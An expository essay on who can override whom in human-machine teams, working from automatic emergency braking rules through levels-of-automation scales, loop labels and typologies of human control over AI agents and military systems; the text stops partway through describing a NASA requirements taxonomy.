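# Who Can Override Whom: Control Relations and Override Authority in Human-Machine Teams

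## What does it mean to hold authority over a machine?

Override authority is permission to cancel or replace what another party to a shared task is doing or is about to do. In a human-machine team, either the person or the automated system can hold it. For example, a pilot can disconnect an autopilot, and a car can brake when its driver has not. Engineers face the question of who can override whom in aircraft, cars, weapons, hospital equipment and, more recently, software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. These fields share much of their vocabulary, and the automatic emergency brake is enough to introduce it.

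### One brake, four parties

An emergency braking system uses cameras and radar to scan the road ahead for an imminent collision. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the system applies the brakes if the driver has not done so and adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Many other countries approve such systems under UN Regulation No. 152, a technical rule for cars and vans. *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, reproduces the regulation's text.

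If a driver is closing on a stopped car at 60 km/h and has not noticed it, the UN rule requires the system to sound or show a warning, normally at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, which cuts the speed by about 18 km/h every second. It does not need anyone's consent to do this. Its power over the other parties ends there, since it cannot change the carmaker's settings or the regulator's rule.

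The introduction to the UN rule says the driver can cancel the braking "at any time through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. The corresponding rule for trucks and buses, published on EUR-Lex, has the same sentence. The driver can also switch the system off, but only if the carmaker has fitted a control for that. The control must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on at the next start.

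The carmaker decides most of how the braking system behaves on the road, in advance and for every car of the model. It chooses which driver actions count as cancelling the brake and gives the testing body a list of them. It also decides whether to include an off switch and lists the situations, such as towing or a car wash, in which the system switches itself off. It can still change the system after the sale. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) reports that carmakers send software updates over the air, and IHS Markit lists Toyota, Subaru, Ford, Honda and GM among the makers with US recalls to fix unexpected braking.

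A regulator holds authority over a car without operating it. Under the UN rule, a national authority approves a type of vehicle, and the carmaker must notify that authority of changes that affect the type. The authority can then accept the change or demand more tests, and it can withdraw approval if the cars produced do not match the approved type.

A comparison with the United States shows how much the driver's position depends on the regulator. The American rule, published in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, bars carmakers from fitting a control that turns off the braking system, except in police vehicles, towing mode, low-range four-wheel drive and a few similar cases. The rule applies to cars built from September 2029, but the agency proposed on 24 November 2026 to move that date to 2031, as NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends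 Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports. For now, carmakers are largely responsible for the automatic braking already in American cars. Twenty of them have fitted it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary pledge, which they completed this year, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute.

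### Control, ability, authority, responsibility

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, separates four words that everyday speech runs together.

*Control* is the power to influence a situation so that it develops as the controlling party prefers. It normally needs a working loop in which the party perceives the situation, selects an action, carries it out and perceives the result. *Ability* is having the skill and resources, including time, to exercise control. *Authority* is what a party may and may not do, and designers usually settle it before anyone uses the machine. *Responsibility* starts as a duty to see to something and, after the event, becomes an obligation to answer for what happened.

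The inattentive driver at 60 km/h has full authority to brake but is momentarily unable to, because the first step of the loop is missing. The braking system has the ability and a narrow authority. If it fails and the cars collide, the system cannot be held responsible, so responsibility must fall on the driver, the carmaker or perhaps the firm that supplied the sensor. Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but control also requires somebody to act. Designers try to keep ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent with one another, for instance by giving no party more authority than it has ability. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect these four terms with autonomy and accountability to model what it takes for people to keep meaningful control of a system.

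Saying that a machine has authority is shorthand for saying that its designers or regulators have arranged for it to act in certain conditions without waiting for human approval. The shorthand is useful because the same terms then apply to both members of the team, but people made the arrangement and could have made it differently.

There are two kinds of authority: *control authority*, which is permission to carry out a given share of the control, and *change authority*, which is permission to alter how the parties share it. On a clear road, the driver has control authority over speed and steering. The braking system has control authority over the brakes only when it detects an imminent collision. At that moment it also exercises change authority, because it takes over the brakes without the driver's approval. A driver who floors the accelerator to take control back also exercises change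 authority.

The American ban on an off switch leaves the system's control authority over the brakes unchanged, but it removes part of the driver's change authority, the choice to make a trip without the system. The carmaker also loses the ability to offer that choice. A description that recorded only who works the brakes in an emergency would not show the difference between the American rule and the UN one.

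### Approval, veto, takeover and stop

An override is any act by which one party replaces or cancels what the other is doing or about to do. The three forms of override are veto, takeover and stop, which differ in when they occur and what happens to the task. Approval is related to these, but approving an action does not override it.

| Act | When it comes | What becomes of the task | In the braking case |
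|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action, which waits for it | The machine goes ahead | None: the brakes do not wait for consent |
| Veto | Before the action, which would otherwise go ahead | The blocked action does not happen | Flooring the accelerator during the warning, if that keeps the brakes from engaging |
| Takeover | During the action | The party that steps in carries the task on | Flooring the accelerator once the car is braking |
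| Stop | During the action, or after it to prevent another | The machine's activity ends and nobody takes its task over | Switching the system off before a trip |

Approval and veto both come before the action, but they differ in what happens when the person is silent. A machine that needs approval does not act until the person gives it. If the person has only a veto, the machine acts unless they object in time, so a distracted person has in effect agreed. Emergency braking has to work by veto because it is meant for drivers who are not responding.

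The same foot movement can be a veto or a takeover, depending on whether the brakes have engaged, and less than a second may separate the two. After a takeover, somebody is still managing the car's speed, but after a stop, when the driver has switched the system off, nothing in the car can detect a collision that the driver fails to see. That is presumably why the UN rule makes switching the system off so much harder than cancelling a single braking action.

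Machines can perform these acts too. When the system brakes for an inattentive driver, it takes over part of the driving, and the driver may take it back a moment later. None of these acts can undo what has already happened. A driver who switches the system off after a false alarm prevents another on that trip, but can't reverse the braking or how the driver behind responded to it.

In the table, "approval" means that a person permits a single action while the machine waits. Regulators also grant approval to vehicle types, but that approval covers a design and everything the design will later do.

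### The right, the means, and the time and knowledge

In April 2025 Joanna Peyrache was driving her Peugeot 208 at 120 km/h on a French motorway when, by her account in The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, the car braked to a standstill on a clear, dry day with nothing ahead of it. The vehicle behind ran into hers, and several people were injured. By the middle of that year, more than 300 other drivers had described similar incidents in detail, Brussels Signal reports. These drivers' accounts do not establish how often cars brake for no reason, or why. Peyrache's car was a 2020 model, older than the EU's requirement that every new car have automatic emergency braking, so the current rules may not have governed it.

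In September 2025, France raised the complaints, together with a fatal crash in Paris, at the UN working party that maintains the braking rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The representative of OICA, the international association of carmakers, answered that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. He also noted that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and wondered whether the braking rules were the main cause.

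His first point is correct, so the driver has both the right to override the system and a pedal to do it with. But the drivers were complaining about something else. A question put to the government in France's Assemblée nationale describes cars that brake violently without the driver being able to intervene in time. At 9 metres per second squared, about what good tyres manage on a dry road, a car goes from 120 km/h to a standstill in under four seconds. Within that time, and before the car behind reaches it, the driver has to notice the braking, judge that the road is empty, and press the accelerator while the car is braking as if to avoid a crash. A driver might reasonably hesitate in case the system has detected something real.

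Being able to override a machine therefore depends on three conditions: the *right* to override, which rules establish; a working *means*, such as a pedal or switch and software that responds to it; and the *time and knowledge* to use that means, which depend on the situation and the person. The UN provision on cancelling the brake requires the carmaker to give its list of recognised actions to the testing body but does not mention giving it to the driver, so a driver may not know which actions work. A driver who does know the right action may still not find it under pressure. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which a conflict of authority with a machine narrowed the operator's attention and led the operator to persist in a course of action. If the same happens in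 driving, the surprise of being overruled reduces the driver's capacity to override the machine in turn.

A driver can also meet all three conditions and gain very little. One woman in The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* switches her emergency braking off every time she uses the car. She knows how to do it and has the time she needs, but she cannot make the choice last. No carmaker could let her, because the UN rule requires an approved system to come back on whenever the car starts. A fair argument for that requirement is that a driver who switched the system off once in annoyance would otherwise go without it for years, and so would everyone else who drove the car. The rule's introduction also says that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

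### The pair and the structure above it

These drivers could take further action only outside the car. The woman who switches off her automatic braking went back to the dealership several times without result, then joined a group of drivers in legal action. The group's lawyer wants to identify every party that may be responsible, possibly including the device suppliers. The French market surveillance service, which checks vehicles already on sale, opened an inquiry and collects reports through an online form, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*. The UN working party agreed to hold a workshop in January 2026, and in March its parent body endorsed a new group on emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

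The question of who overrides whom arises at two levels. The first is the *human-machine pair*, or dyad, in which one person and one automated system work on the same task. Its *control relation* determines which of them decides, acts, approves and intervenes. The second is the *governance architecture*, the laws, organisations, roles and technical permissions that determine who may hold, use, limit or withdraw an override across many deployments. The carmaker, the regulator and the legislature belong to this level. In 2021 the US Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to require emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), so the American regulator was carrying out an instruction when it wrote its rule.

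Within the pair, the driver has authority over the next few seconds, because pressing the accelerator overrides the brake. Studying only the driver and the car doesn't explain why pressing the accelerator counts as an override, or why the car has an off switch in one country and may not have one in another. The two levels also operate at very different speeds. A driver's override takes effect at once, but only in one car and only until the braking ends. Congress gave its instruction in 2021, the regulator issued the rule in 2024, and the rule will bind carmakers in 2029 at the earliest, after which it will apply to almost every new car sold in the country.

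## What do the scales of automation say about override?

Researchers and regulators usually describe the control relation in a human-machine pair with a *level of automation*, a step on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots, and another classifies driving systems. Both show how much of a task the machine does, but they show much less consistently what a person may still block, take over or stop.

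### Ten levels of deciding

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how far a computer could help a person operate an undersea robot from a distance, and distinguished ten ways of dividing a decision between person and computer. The usual wording today comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and the middle column below follows it closely.

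| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts or ignores it, and acts |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | Approves; without approval nothing happens |
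| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | Vetoes in time, or the action goes ahead |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything, ignoring the human | Has no role |

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision. That authority passes from the human to the machine between levels 5 and 6. The machine needs the human's approval to act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a restricted time. Automatic emergency braking is close to level 6. But the scale doesn't specify how long the restricted time is, so a braking system that gives the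 driver 0.8 seconds and an office program that gives the user a day both count as level 6.

From level 7 upwards the person cannot prevent the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns about it. That information can still matter for override, since someone who learns of a bad action may be able to stop the next one. But the scale has no entry for stopping a machine or taking over from it partway through, though engineers of the time knew both well. An experimental manipulator at MIT let its operator take control of the arm by pulling on the control stick, or halt all movement with a stop button. A manipulator without those controls could have had the same level on the scale.

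The scale also covers only a person's power over a computer's decision. It has no level for a machine that blocks what a person is trying to do.

### Four stages of a task

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Designers can set a level of automation for each stage separately. A satellite navigation device, for example, finds the car's position, collects traffic reports and estimates journey times automatically, which puts the first two stages near the top of the scale. It might then offer three routes, which is level 3 for the choice stage, and it leaves the driving to the driver, which is level 1 for the last stage.

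A single number for the whole device would not show where the driver can override it. The driver can reject all three routes but cannot consider a road that the device left out because its map was old. A veto at the choosing stage applies only to the options that the earlier stages produced. The ten levels fit those earlier stages poorly because Sheridan and Verplank wrote them for decisions, and it is unclear what vetoing a measurement would mean.

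### Who must respond when a car reaches its limits?

The car industry uses a different scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an engineering association, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels differ mainly in who must respond when the system reaches its limits, either because something in it fails or because the car is about to leave the conditions the system was made for, such as slow traffic on a motorway.

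At Levels 0 to 2 the driver must respond to problems. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver supervises it throughout and has to notice its failures unaided. At Level 3 the system does all the driving but issues a "request to intervene" when it needs a human to take over. The person in the driver's seat, whom the standard calls the fallback-ready user, must then do so in good time. If nobody does, the car may take a measure such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 the system must handle such situations without human help, by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop. Level 5 works in the same way but on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

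The drafters wanted a sharp boundary between Levels 2 and 3. One of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, that there is no such thing as "Level 2-plus", a label for systems that seem to fall between the two.

The duty to step in described above is different from permission to do so. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the standard's table of roles, which lists the permission in separate entries. At Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages as soon as the driver asks. A passenger in a Level 4 car has no duty to drive but may ask the system to disengage, and may then become the driver. At Level 5, the system may delay disengaging when asked. It disengages only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition or somebody is driving, presumably so that a moving car is never left without a driver.

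Under the standard, nobody in a Level 4 car has to intervene, but the level does not forbid it. Readers easily confuse having no duty to intervene with having no permission to. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, makes this mistake when it says that at Level 4 "the driver is not allowed to intervene". A carmaker may choose to build a Level 4 car without a steering wheel, but the level does not require this.

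Two further features of the standard limit what we can learn about override from a level. A level describes the role that the design assigns to each party, regardless of what they do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. The standard also excludes systems that intervene only momentarily, so automatic emergency braking has no SAE level.

### In, on and out of the loop

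People who write about weapons, medicine or software often replace numbered levels with the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human *on the loop* watches while the machine acts and can intervene. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine acts with no human oversight at the time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the same three positions to score the risk of a company's AI agents, alongside a five-level scale that runs from the user as operator to the user as observer.

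The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to remember because they leave out so much detail. A doctor who writes every prescription from scratch is in the loop, and so is one who clicks "accept" on the hundredth suggestion of the day. "On the loop" covers a person who can block the next action, a person who can take over the controls, and a person who can only shut the system down. The label also doesn't specify how many seconds any of them would have to act.

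In human factors research, "out of the loop" also describes people who have lost track of what a machine is doing, even if they are supposed to be watching it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee, warns that this is most likely when a machine handles an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it. A supervisor whom the design documents describe as on the loop can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense.

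### A drug order under three schemes

An imaginary hospital system for prescribing antibiotics shows how much each scheme captures. The system reads a patient's blood tests and records, works out the likely infection and recommends one drug to the doctor. If the doctor does not reject the drug within ten minutes, the system sends the order to the pharmacy and notifies the doctor. Until the first dose, the doctor can withdraw the order and write a different one. The doctor can also switch off automatic ordering for that patient. If the patient's kidney results are missing, the system orders nothing and hands the case to the doctor. The nurse can refuse to give the drug.

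On the ten-level scale, choosing the drug is at level 6. Acquiring information is at level 10 because the doctor has no say in which records the system reads. Analyzing it is at level 8 if the system explains its reasoning only on request. Carrying out the choice is at level 7 because the system sends the order and then reports it.

SAE's levels apply only to driving, but the question of who must take over, and when, also arises in a hospital. The system resembles a Level 3 car because the doctor has to step in when the kidney results are missing, and because it gives up control as soon as the doctor asks. The doctor's role is called human-on-the-loop.

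| Power in the hospital | Ten levels, by stage | SAE's roles | Loop label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor rejects the drug within ten minutes (veto) | Level 6, without the length of time | Blank | On the loop |
| The doctor withdraws the order and writes another (takeover) | Blank | The system lets go on request | On the loop |
| The doctor switches off automatic ordering (stop) | Blank | The system lets go on request | On the loop |
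| The doctor must take the case when results are missing | Blank | Level 3 | Blank |
| The nurse refuses to give the drug | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The ten-level scale covers the veto but little else. SAE's roles cover the handover and the release, but not rejecting one action while leaving the system in charge of the rest. The loop label applies to three of the doctor's powers at once, so the hospital could remove any two of them without having to change the label.

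Suppose the hospital now changes one setting so that the system waits for the doctor's approval. The choice of drug moves from level 6 to level 5, and the doctor moves from on the loop to in the loop. The answer to SAE's question stays the same, because the doctor must still take the case when results are missing. Two people using different schemes could therefore disagree about whether anything important had changed.

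The nurse has the last chance to prevent a mistake, but the nurse's row is blank because all three schemes describe a machine and its user, and the nurse is neither.

### Are levels worth keeping?

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues trace such gaps to the idea of a level itself. They argue that levels hide how people and machines depend on each other, because a level assigns each piece of work to one side or the other as if the two could be swapped. In the hospital, the doctor can judge a recommendation only if the system shows which results it used, and the system can avoid a dangerous drug only if somebody has entered the patient's allergies. If either of these fails, the doctor's veto is of little use, but the system is still rated level 6. The National Academies describe the group's alternative, which analyses how people and machines could support each other under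 different divisions of the work.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) treats automation as delegation by a supervisor to a subordinate. It keeps the idea of levels but defines each level as a combination of the task, the resources and the authority that the supervisor hands over. For example, an assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has a bigger task than one told which flight to book. An assistant who can make $5,000 decisions has more resources than one who must ask about anything over $100, and one who can buy the tickets without showing anybody the itinerary has more authority.

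Miller's categories of authority define override more precisely than the ten levels do. Under "inform", the subordinate acts and reports, and the supervisor cannot intervene. Under "override", the subordinate goes ahead, perhaps after an agreed delay, unless the supervisor steps in. Under "approval", the subordinate has to wait for the supervisor's consent. The supervisor can choose a different category for each part of a job, so the hospital might allow override for common antibiotics and require approval for scarce ones. Miller does not specify which party is the supervisor, so the scheme can also describe a machine that overrules a person. The scheme cannot guarantee that an override will work, because, as Miller concedes, the supervisor may not intervene in time and intervening may make the system unstable.

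Other critics doubt that levels of automation predict how well people perform. David Kaber of North Carolina State University defended the levels in the opening paper of a journal's special issue, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that after 65 years it was time to consider giving them up. The main evidence in favour was a 2014 analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation helps when all goes well but can make matters worse when it fails. Only four of those studies included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning added an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to those four. A higher level of automation was associated with better routine performance in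 one of the five studies, worse performance in another, and no clear difference in the remaining three.

They also report that some practitioners have tried levels of automation and dropped them. Several airlines gave their pilots rigid definitions of levels, then found that pilots combine autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that do not form an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

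This evidence counts against using levels to predict performance in complex work, although five studies are too few to settle the question. It matters less for the use of levels as a vocabulary. According to the National Academies, Kaber and Mica Endsley answer critics by arguing that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that levels can change while a system is running, and that designers must make the choices that levels describe whether or not they use a scale. Cummings adds that levels gave engineers a language for comparing designs and were never meant as strict design rules.

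The defenders' best example is regulation. SAE International says one purpose of its levels is to settle which systems a law or standard covers, and Liu and colleagues cite the levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. A law needs a clear dividing line, and whether a person in the car must be ready to drive provides one. The levels are still disputed, however. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) traces both their development and the criticism of them, and Jamieson and Skraaning question how well the standard can guide regulators when it leaves out emergency braking.

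Regulators have dealt with that omission by writing override requirements into their rules. The UN regulation on emergency braking, for example, specifies how cancelling the braking and the off switch should work, which a carmaker could not have determined from a level of automation.

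## How do other typologies classify the relationship itself?

Automation scales rank a system by how much of the task it does. Researchers have also sorted human-machine pairs by how predictable the machine is, when people exercise control, which party ranks higher and what role the user plays. Each affects override, though few of the typologies were written to address it.

### Automation crossed with autonomy

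A veto is easier to use on a machine whose behaviour the user can foresee. In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) account for this by combining two scales. *Automation* is the machine's share of the task, and *technical autonomy* is how independently the machine does its share. They intended the taxonomy for lawyers and managers who have to assign responsibility but may have no technical training.

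| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine suggests options and the human decides | Deterministic: an input always gives the same output, and the user can trace every step |
| 2 | The machine acts after the human approves | Non-transparent: the output is still fixed, but the user cannot trace the steps |
| 3 | The machine acts unless the human vetoes | Indetermined: the same input can give different outputs |
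| 4 | The machine acts and then informs the human | Adaptable: the machine also learns from its own experience |
| 5 | The machine acts without informing the human | Open: the machine also draws on other systems or outside data |

The automation column is close to a shortened version of the ten-level scale. The autonomy column is new, and two of the authors' examples show what it adds. A diagnostic program that suggests illnesses from a fixed dataset and clear rules belongs at level 1 on both scales. If the program instead orders medication without telling anyone, learns from earlier diagnoses and collects data from networks, it belongs at level 5 on both. They put a self-driving car at automation level 5 because nobody needs to intervene, but its autonomy can range from level 1, if its software is traceable and never learns, to level 5, if it learns and exchanges data with other systems.

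Suppose two diagnostic programs are both at automation level 3, so a doctor can veto either one's prescriptions. If the program is deterministic, the doctor can check how it reached a prescription and can expect the same answer for the next identical patient. An open program may answer differently next week because of data the doctor has never seen. The doctor therefore has much less to base a veto on with the open program, even though the right to veto is the same.

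The grid has two weaknesses as a guide to override. Its autonomy levels add one property at a time, so a program that chooses at random between two equally good drugs, and reports that it did so, fits no level. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that treating each property as present or absent is a simplification. The top automation level also fails to distinguish systems that don't need a person from systems that don't involve one. A self-driving car would be at level 5 even if its passenger could end the trip with a stop button.

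### Control during operation and control through design

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, drew their typology from American policy on weapons and self-driving vehicles between 2012 and 2018. *Direct control* is a person's ability to decide what a system does while it is operating, including the ability to override it. *Indirect control* comes from the system's design. Developers test the system until people can rely on it to behave predictably, and they may also give it ethical rules for situations such as an unavoidable crash.

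Firlej and Taeihagh's typology uses the usual loop terms but defines "in the loop" more narrowly than most writers do. Being in the loop requires "constant and uninterrupted physical control", as when a driver steers a car. An officer who only approves each strike is not in the loop by this definition, but would be by the usual one, which Firlej and Taeihagh themselves use when they discuss weapons. "On the loop" keeps its usual meaning. A remote operator is in the loop when driving the vehicle and on the loop when only stepping in.

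The typology records who operates the system and who intervenes under each type of control, which is useful because it shows that a person with no part in the normal work can still hold an override. But "intervene" is as broad here as in the usual loop labels. Firlej and Taeihagh describe on-the-loop control as a "finger on the button" for weapons and as "hands on the wheel" for cars. Pressing the button is a stop because it ends the attack, whereas taking the wheel is a takeover because the journey continues.

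Direct control does not guarantee judgement. The US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who approves strikes by pressing a button reflexively exercises little judgement, even with control over every aspect of the weapon. It concluded that designers could build judgement into the automation instead. But Firlej and Taeihagh point out that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning, so indirect control through design is weakest for the systems at the top of Simmler and Frischknecht's autonomy scale. They add that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons let officials waive the testing and override requirements in cases of urgent military need, which left only a legal review.

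### Rank, supervision and teaming

Cooperation between a person and a machine is *vertical* if one party ranks above the other and *horizontal* if neither does. A pilot who tells an autopilot which altitude to hold is in a vertical relationship with it. A warehouse worker and a robot that each take the next order from a shared list are in a horizontal one.

An autonomous system can also be the higher party in a vertical relationship. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) distinguishes a system inside the team, acting as a teammate, from one above the team, acting as a coach. The work includes a method for monitoring the dialogue between two fighter pilots, as a step towards such a coach.

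Rank is a poor guide to override authority. A coach can rank above the pilots but have no power to stop them. An emergency brake is below the driver in nearly every respect, yet it can slow the car without the driver's consent. In a horizontal pair, rank doesn't determine who gives way when the parties' actions conflict, so the designer needs a separate rule for cases such as the worker and the robot reaching for the same box.

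In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) draw a related contrast between supervision and teaming. A supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. This is a vertical relationship in which the division of work is mostly fixed in advance. In a team, people and machines reassign tasks and roles as the work goes on. A team can have a captain, so teaming isn't necessarily horizontal.

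Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. These models process too much data too quickly for a supervisor to follow. They are also poor at recognising tasks they cannot do. Because their behaviour varies, a supervisor may not know what a malfunction would look like. Tsamados and colleagues call supervision *negative control* because the person acts only to correct the system when something goes wrong. Under *positive control*, the person contributes to the system's behaviour throughout. For example, an analyst uses negative control when rejecting a finished report, and positive control when checking and redirecting each stage of it.

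They list four requirements for teaming:

- The members need a shared understanding of their tasks, roles and limits.
- They have to tell each other when something changes, including a malfunction.
- They must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it is noticeable.
- They need conventions, which they build up by working together repeatedly.

All four would help a person override a machine at the right moment, because they give the person better information sooner. None determines who prevails if the person and the machine disagree. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming has been mainly about performance and that human control is not central to it. They also cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, most of which used simulated tasks in laboratories.

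The case against supervision also partly applies to teaming. If a model is too unpredictable for a supervisor to recognise a malfunction, its teammates will struggle to form an accurate picture of what it can do. The authors call shared understanding arguably the hardest of the four requirements to meet with foundation models. They also expect that supervision could become the main approach again if developers move to more predictable kinds of AI.

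### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify software agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five roles with one example, a user asking an agent to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The middle column below lists the controls they consider essential for each role.

| User's role | Essential controls | What the user does in the example |
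|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user manages the planning, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Runs the research and asks the agent for summaries |
| Collaborator | Control can pass from agent to user and back, and both can see progress | Edits the plan, shares out the work and takes over if the agent gets stuck |
| Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, not just approval | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
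| Approver | The agent asks for approval of consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions for asking | Supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report |
| Observer | An emergency off-switch | Reads the activity log |

Override authority changes most between collaborator and consultant. A collaborator can take control of the agent's work at any point and edit it freely. A consultant may have no way to do either. If the agent is misreading a set of figures, the consultant can pause it and explain the mistake, but the agent has to make the correction itself. An observer can only shut the agent down, which leaves the rest of its work undone.

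The role names can mislead. An "approver" approves less than an operator does, because an operator's agent acts only when called on or given permission, while an approver's agent does most of its work unasked and stops only for consequential steps or problems it cannot solve. The table lists an off-switch only for the observer, but agents at the other levels may well have one too, since the table gives only the minimum controls for each role.

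Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. In their example, the agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a limited one run unattended on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. If this argument is right, a developer who leaves out a takeover button cannot blame the agent's capability for the omission.

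The argument shows that developers have a choice, though the authors accept that capability still affects which choices are practical. Their proposed way of measuring autonomy is harder to reconcile with this argument, because it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much control its user has. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and an agent that passes counts as level 5, the observer level. If it fails, the tester adds more user involvement each round until it passes. Two agents with identical controls could therefore receive different levels because one is better at the tasks.

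### Who decides, and when, in a military team

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues focus on who makes the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. They hold that control is meaningful only if people make all of these decisions, with enough time and information to make them well. The machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

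They describe ten *team design patterns*, which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Several are easy to follow with a surveillance drone:

- The drone surveys an area by itself while a person watches. If civilians appear, the person takes over and decides whether to fly higher to protect their privacy.
- Before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule.
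- A person gives instructions beforehand and decides again just before the drone carries out the sensitive action.
- The drone detects that a situation is morally sensitive but leaves the decision to a person.
- The drone uses a computational model of morality to make the decision itself.

The first pattern is a takeover and the second is a veto issued in advance. When the drone does the detecting, the person no longer has to watch constantly, but can only decide about situations the drone has recognised. If the drone misses one, the person loses the chance to intervene, and no one notices. Some critics consider the last pattern incompatible with human control, and the authors say the technology is in its infancy.

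The researchers tried out part of this approach with eight soldiers, who walked through a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. Some of the soldiers considered human control important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robots' activities. An early simulation with eight people is not conclusive, but their objection applies to any arrangement that depends on frequent approval.

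In a later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) show that people can have control without an override. Their example is the Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours searching for a particular type of radar and then attacks it without further human involvement. They count this as meaningful human control, provided the person who launched the weapon correctly anticipated the conditions it would meet. The two-hour limit and keeping the weapon out of unpredictable places such as cities both make those conditions easier to anticipate.

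Here the person relies on foresight instead of an override, and the authors' example shows the risk. A person sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings, and the drone comes across a funeral procession. The instructions do not cover funerals, and nobody can change them. The authors accept that control may be lost in such a case. Their patterns also include *goal-based control*, in which the person sets a goal and the system chooses the actions. The person then has to anticipate both the conditions the system will meet and how it will pursue the goal in them.

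### Allocation at run time and fixed limits

The most recent typology, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026), classifies written requirements, the rules that engineers must meet when they build a system. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and ISO standards, and sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories.

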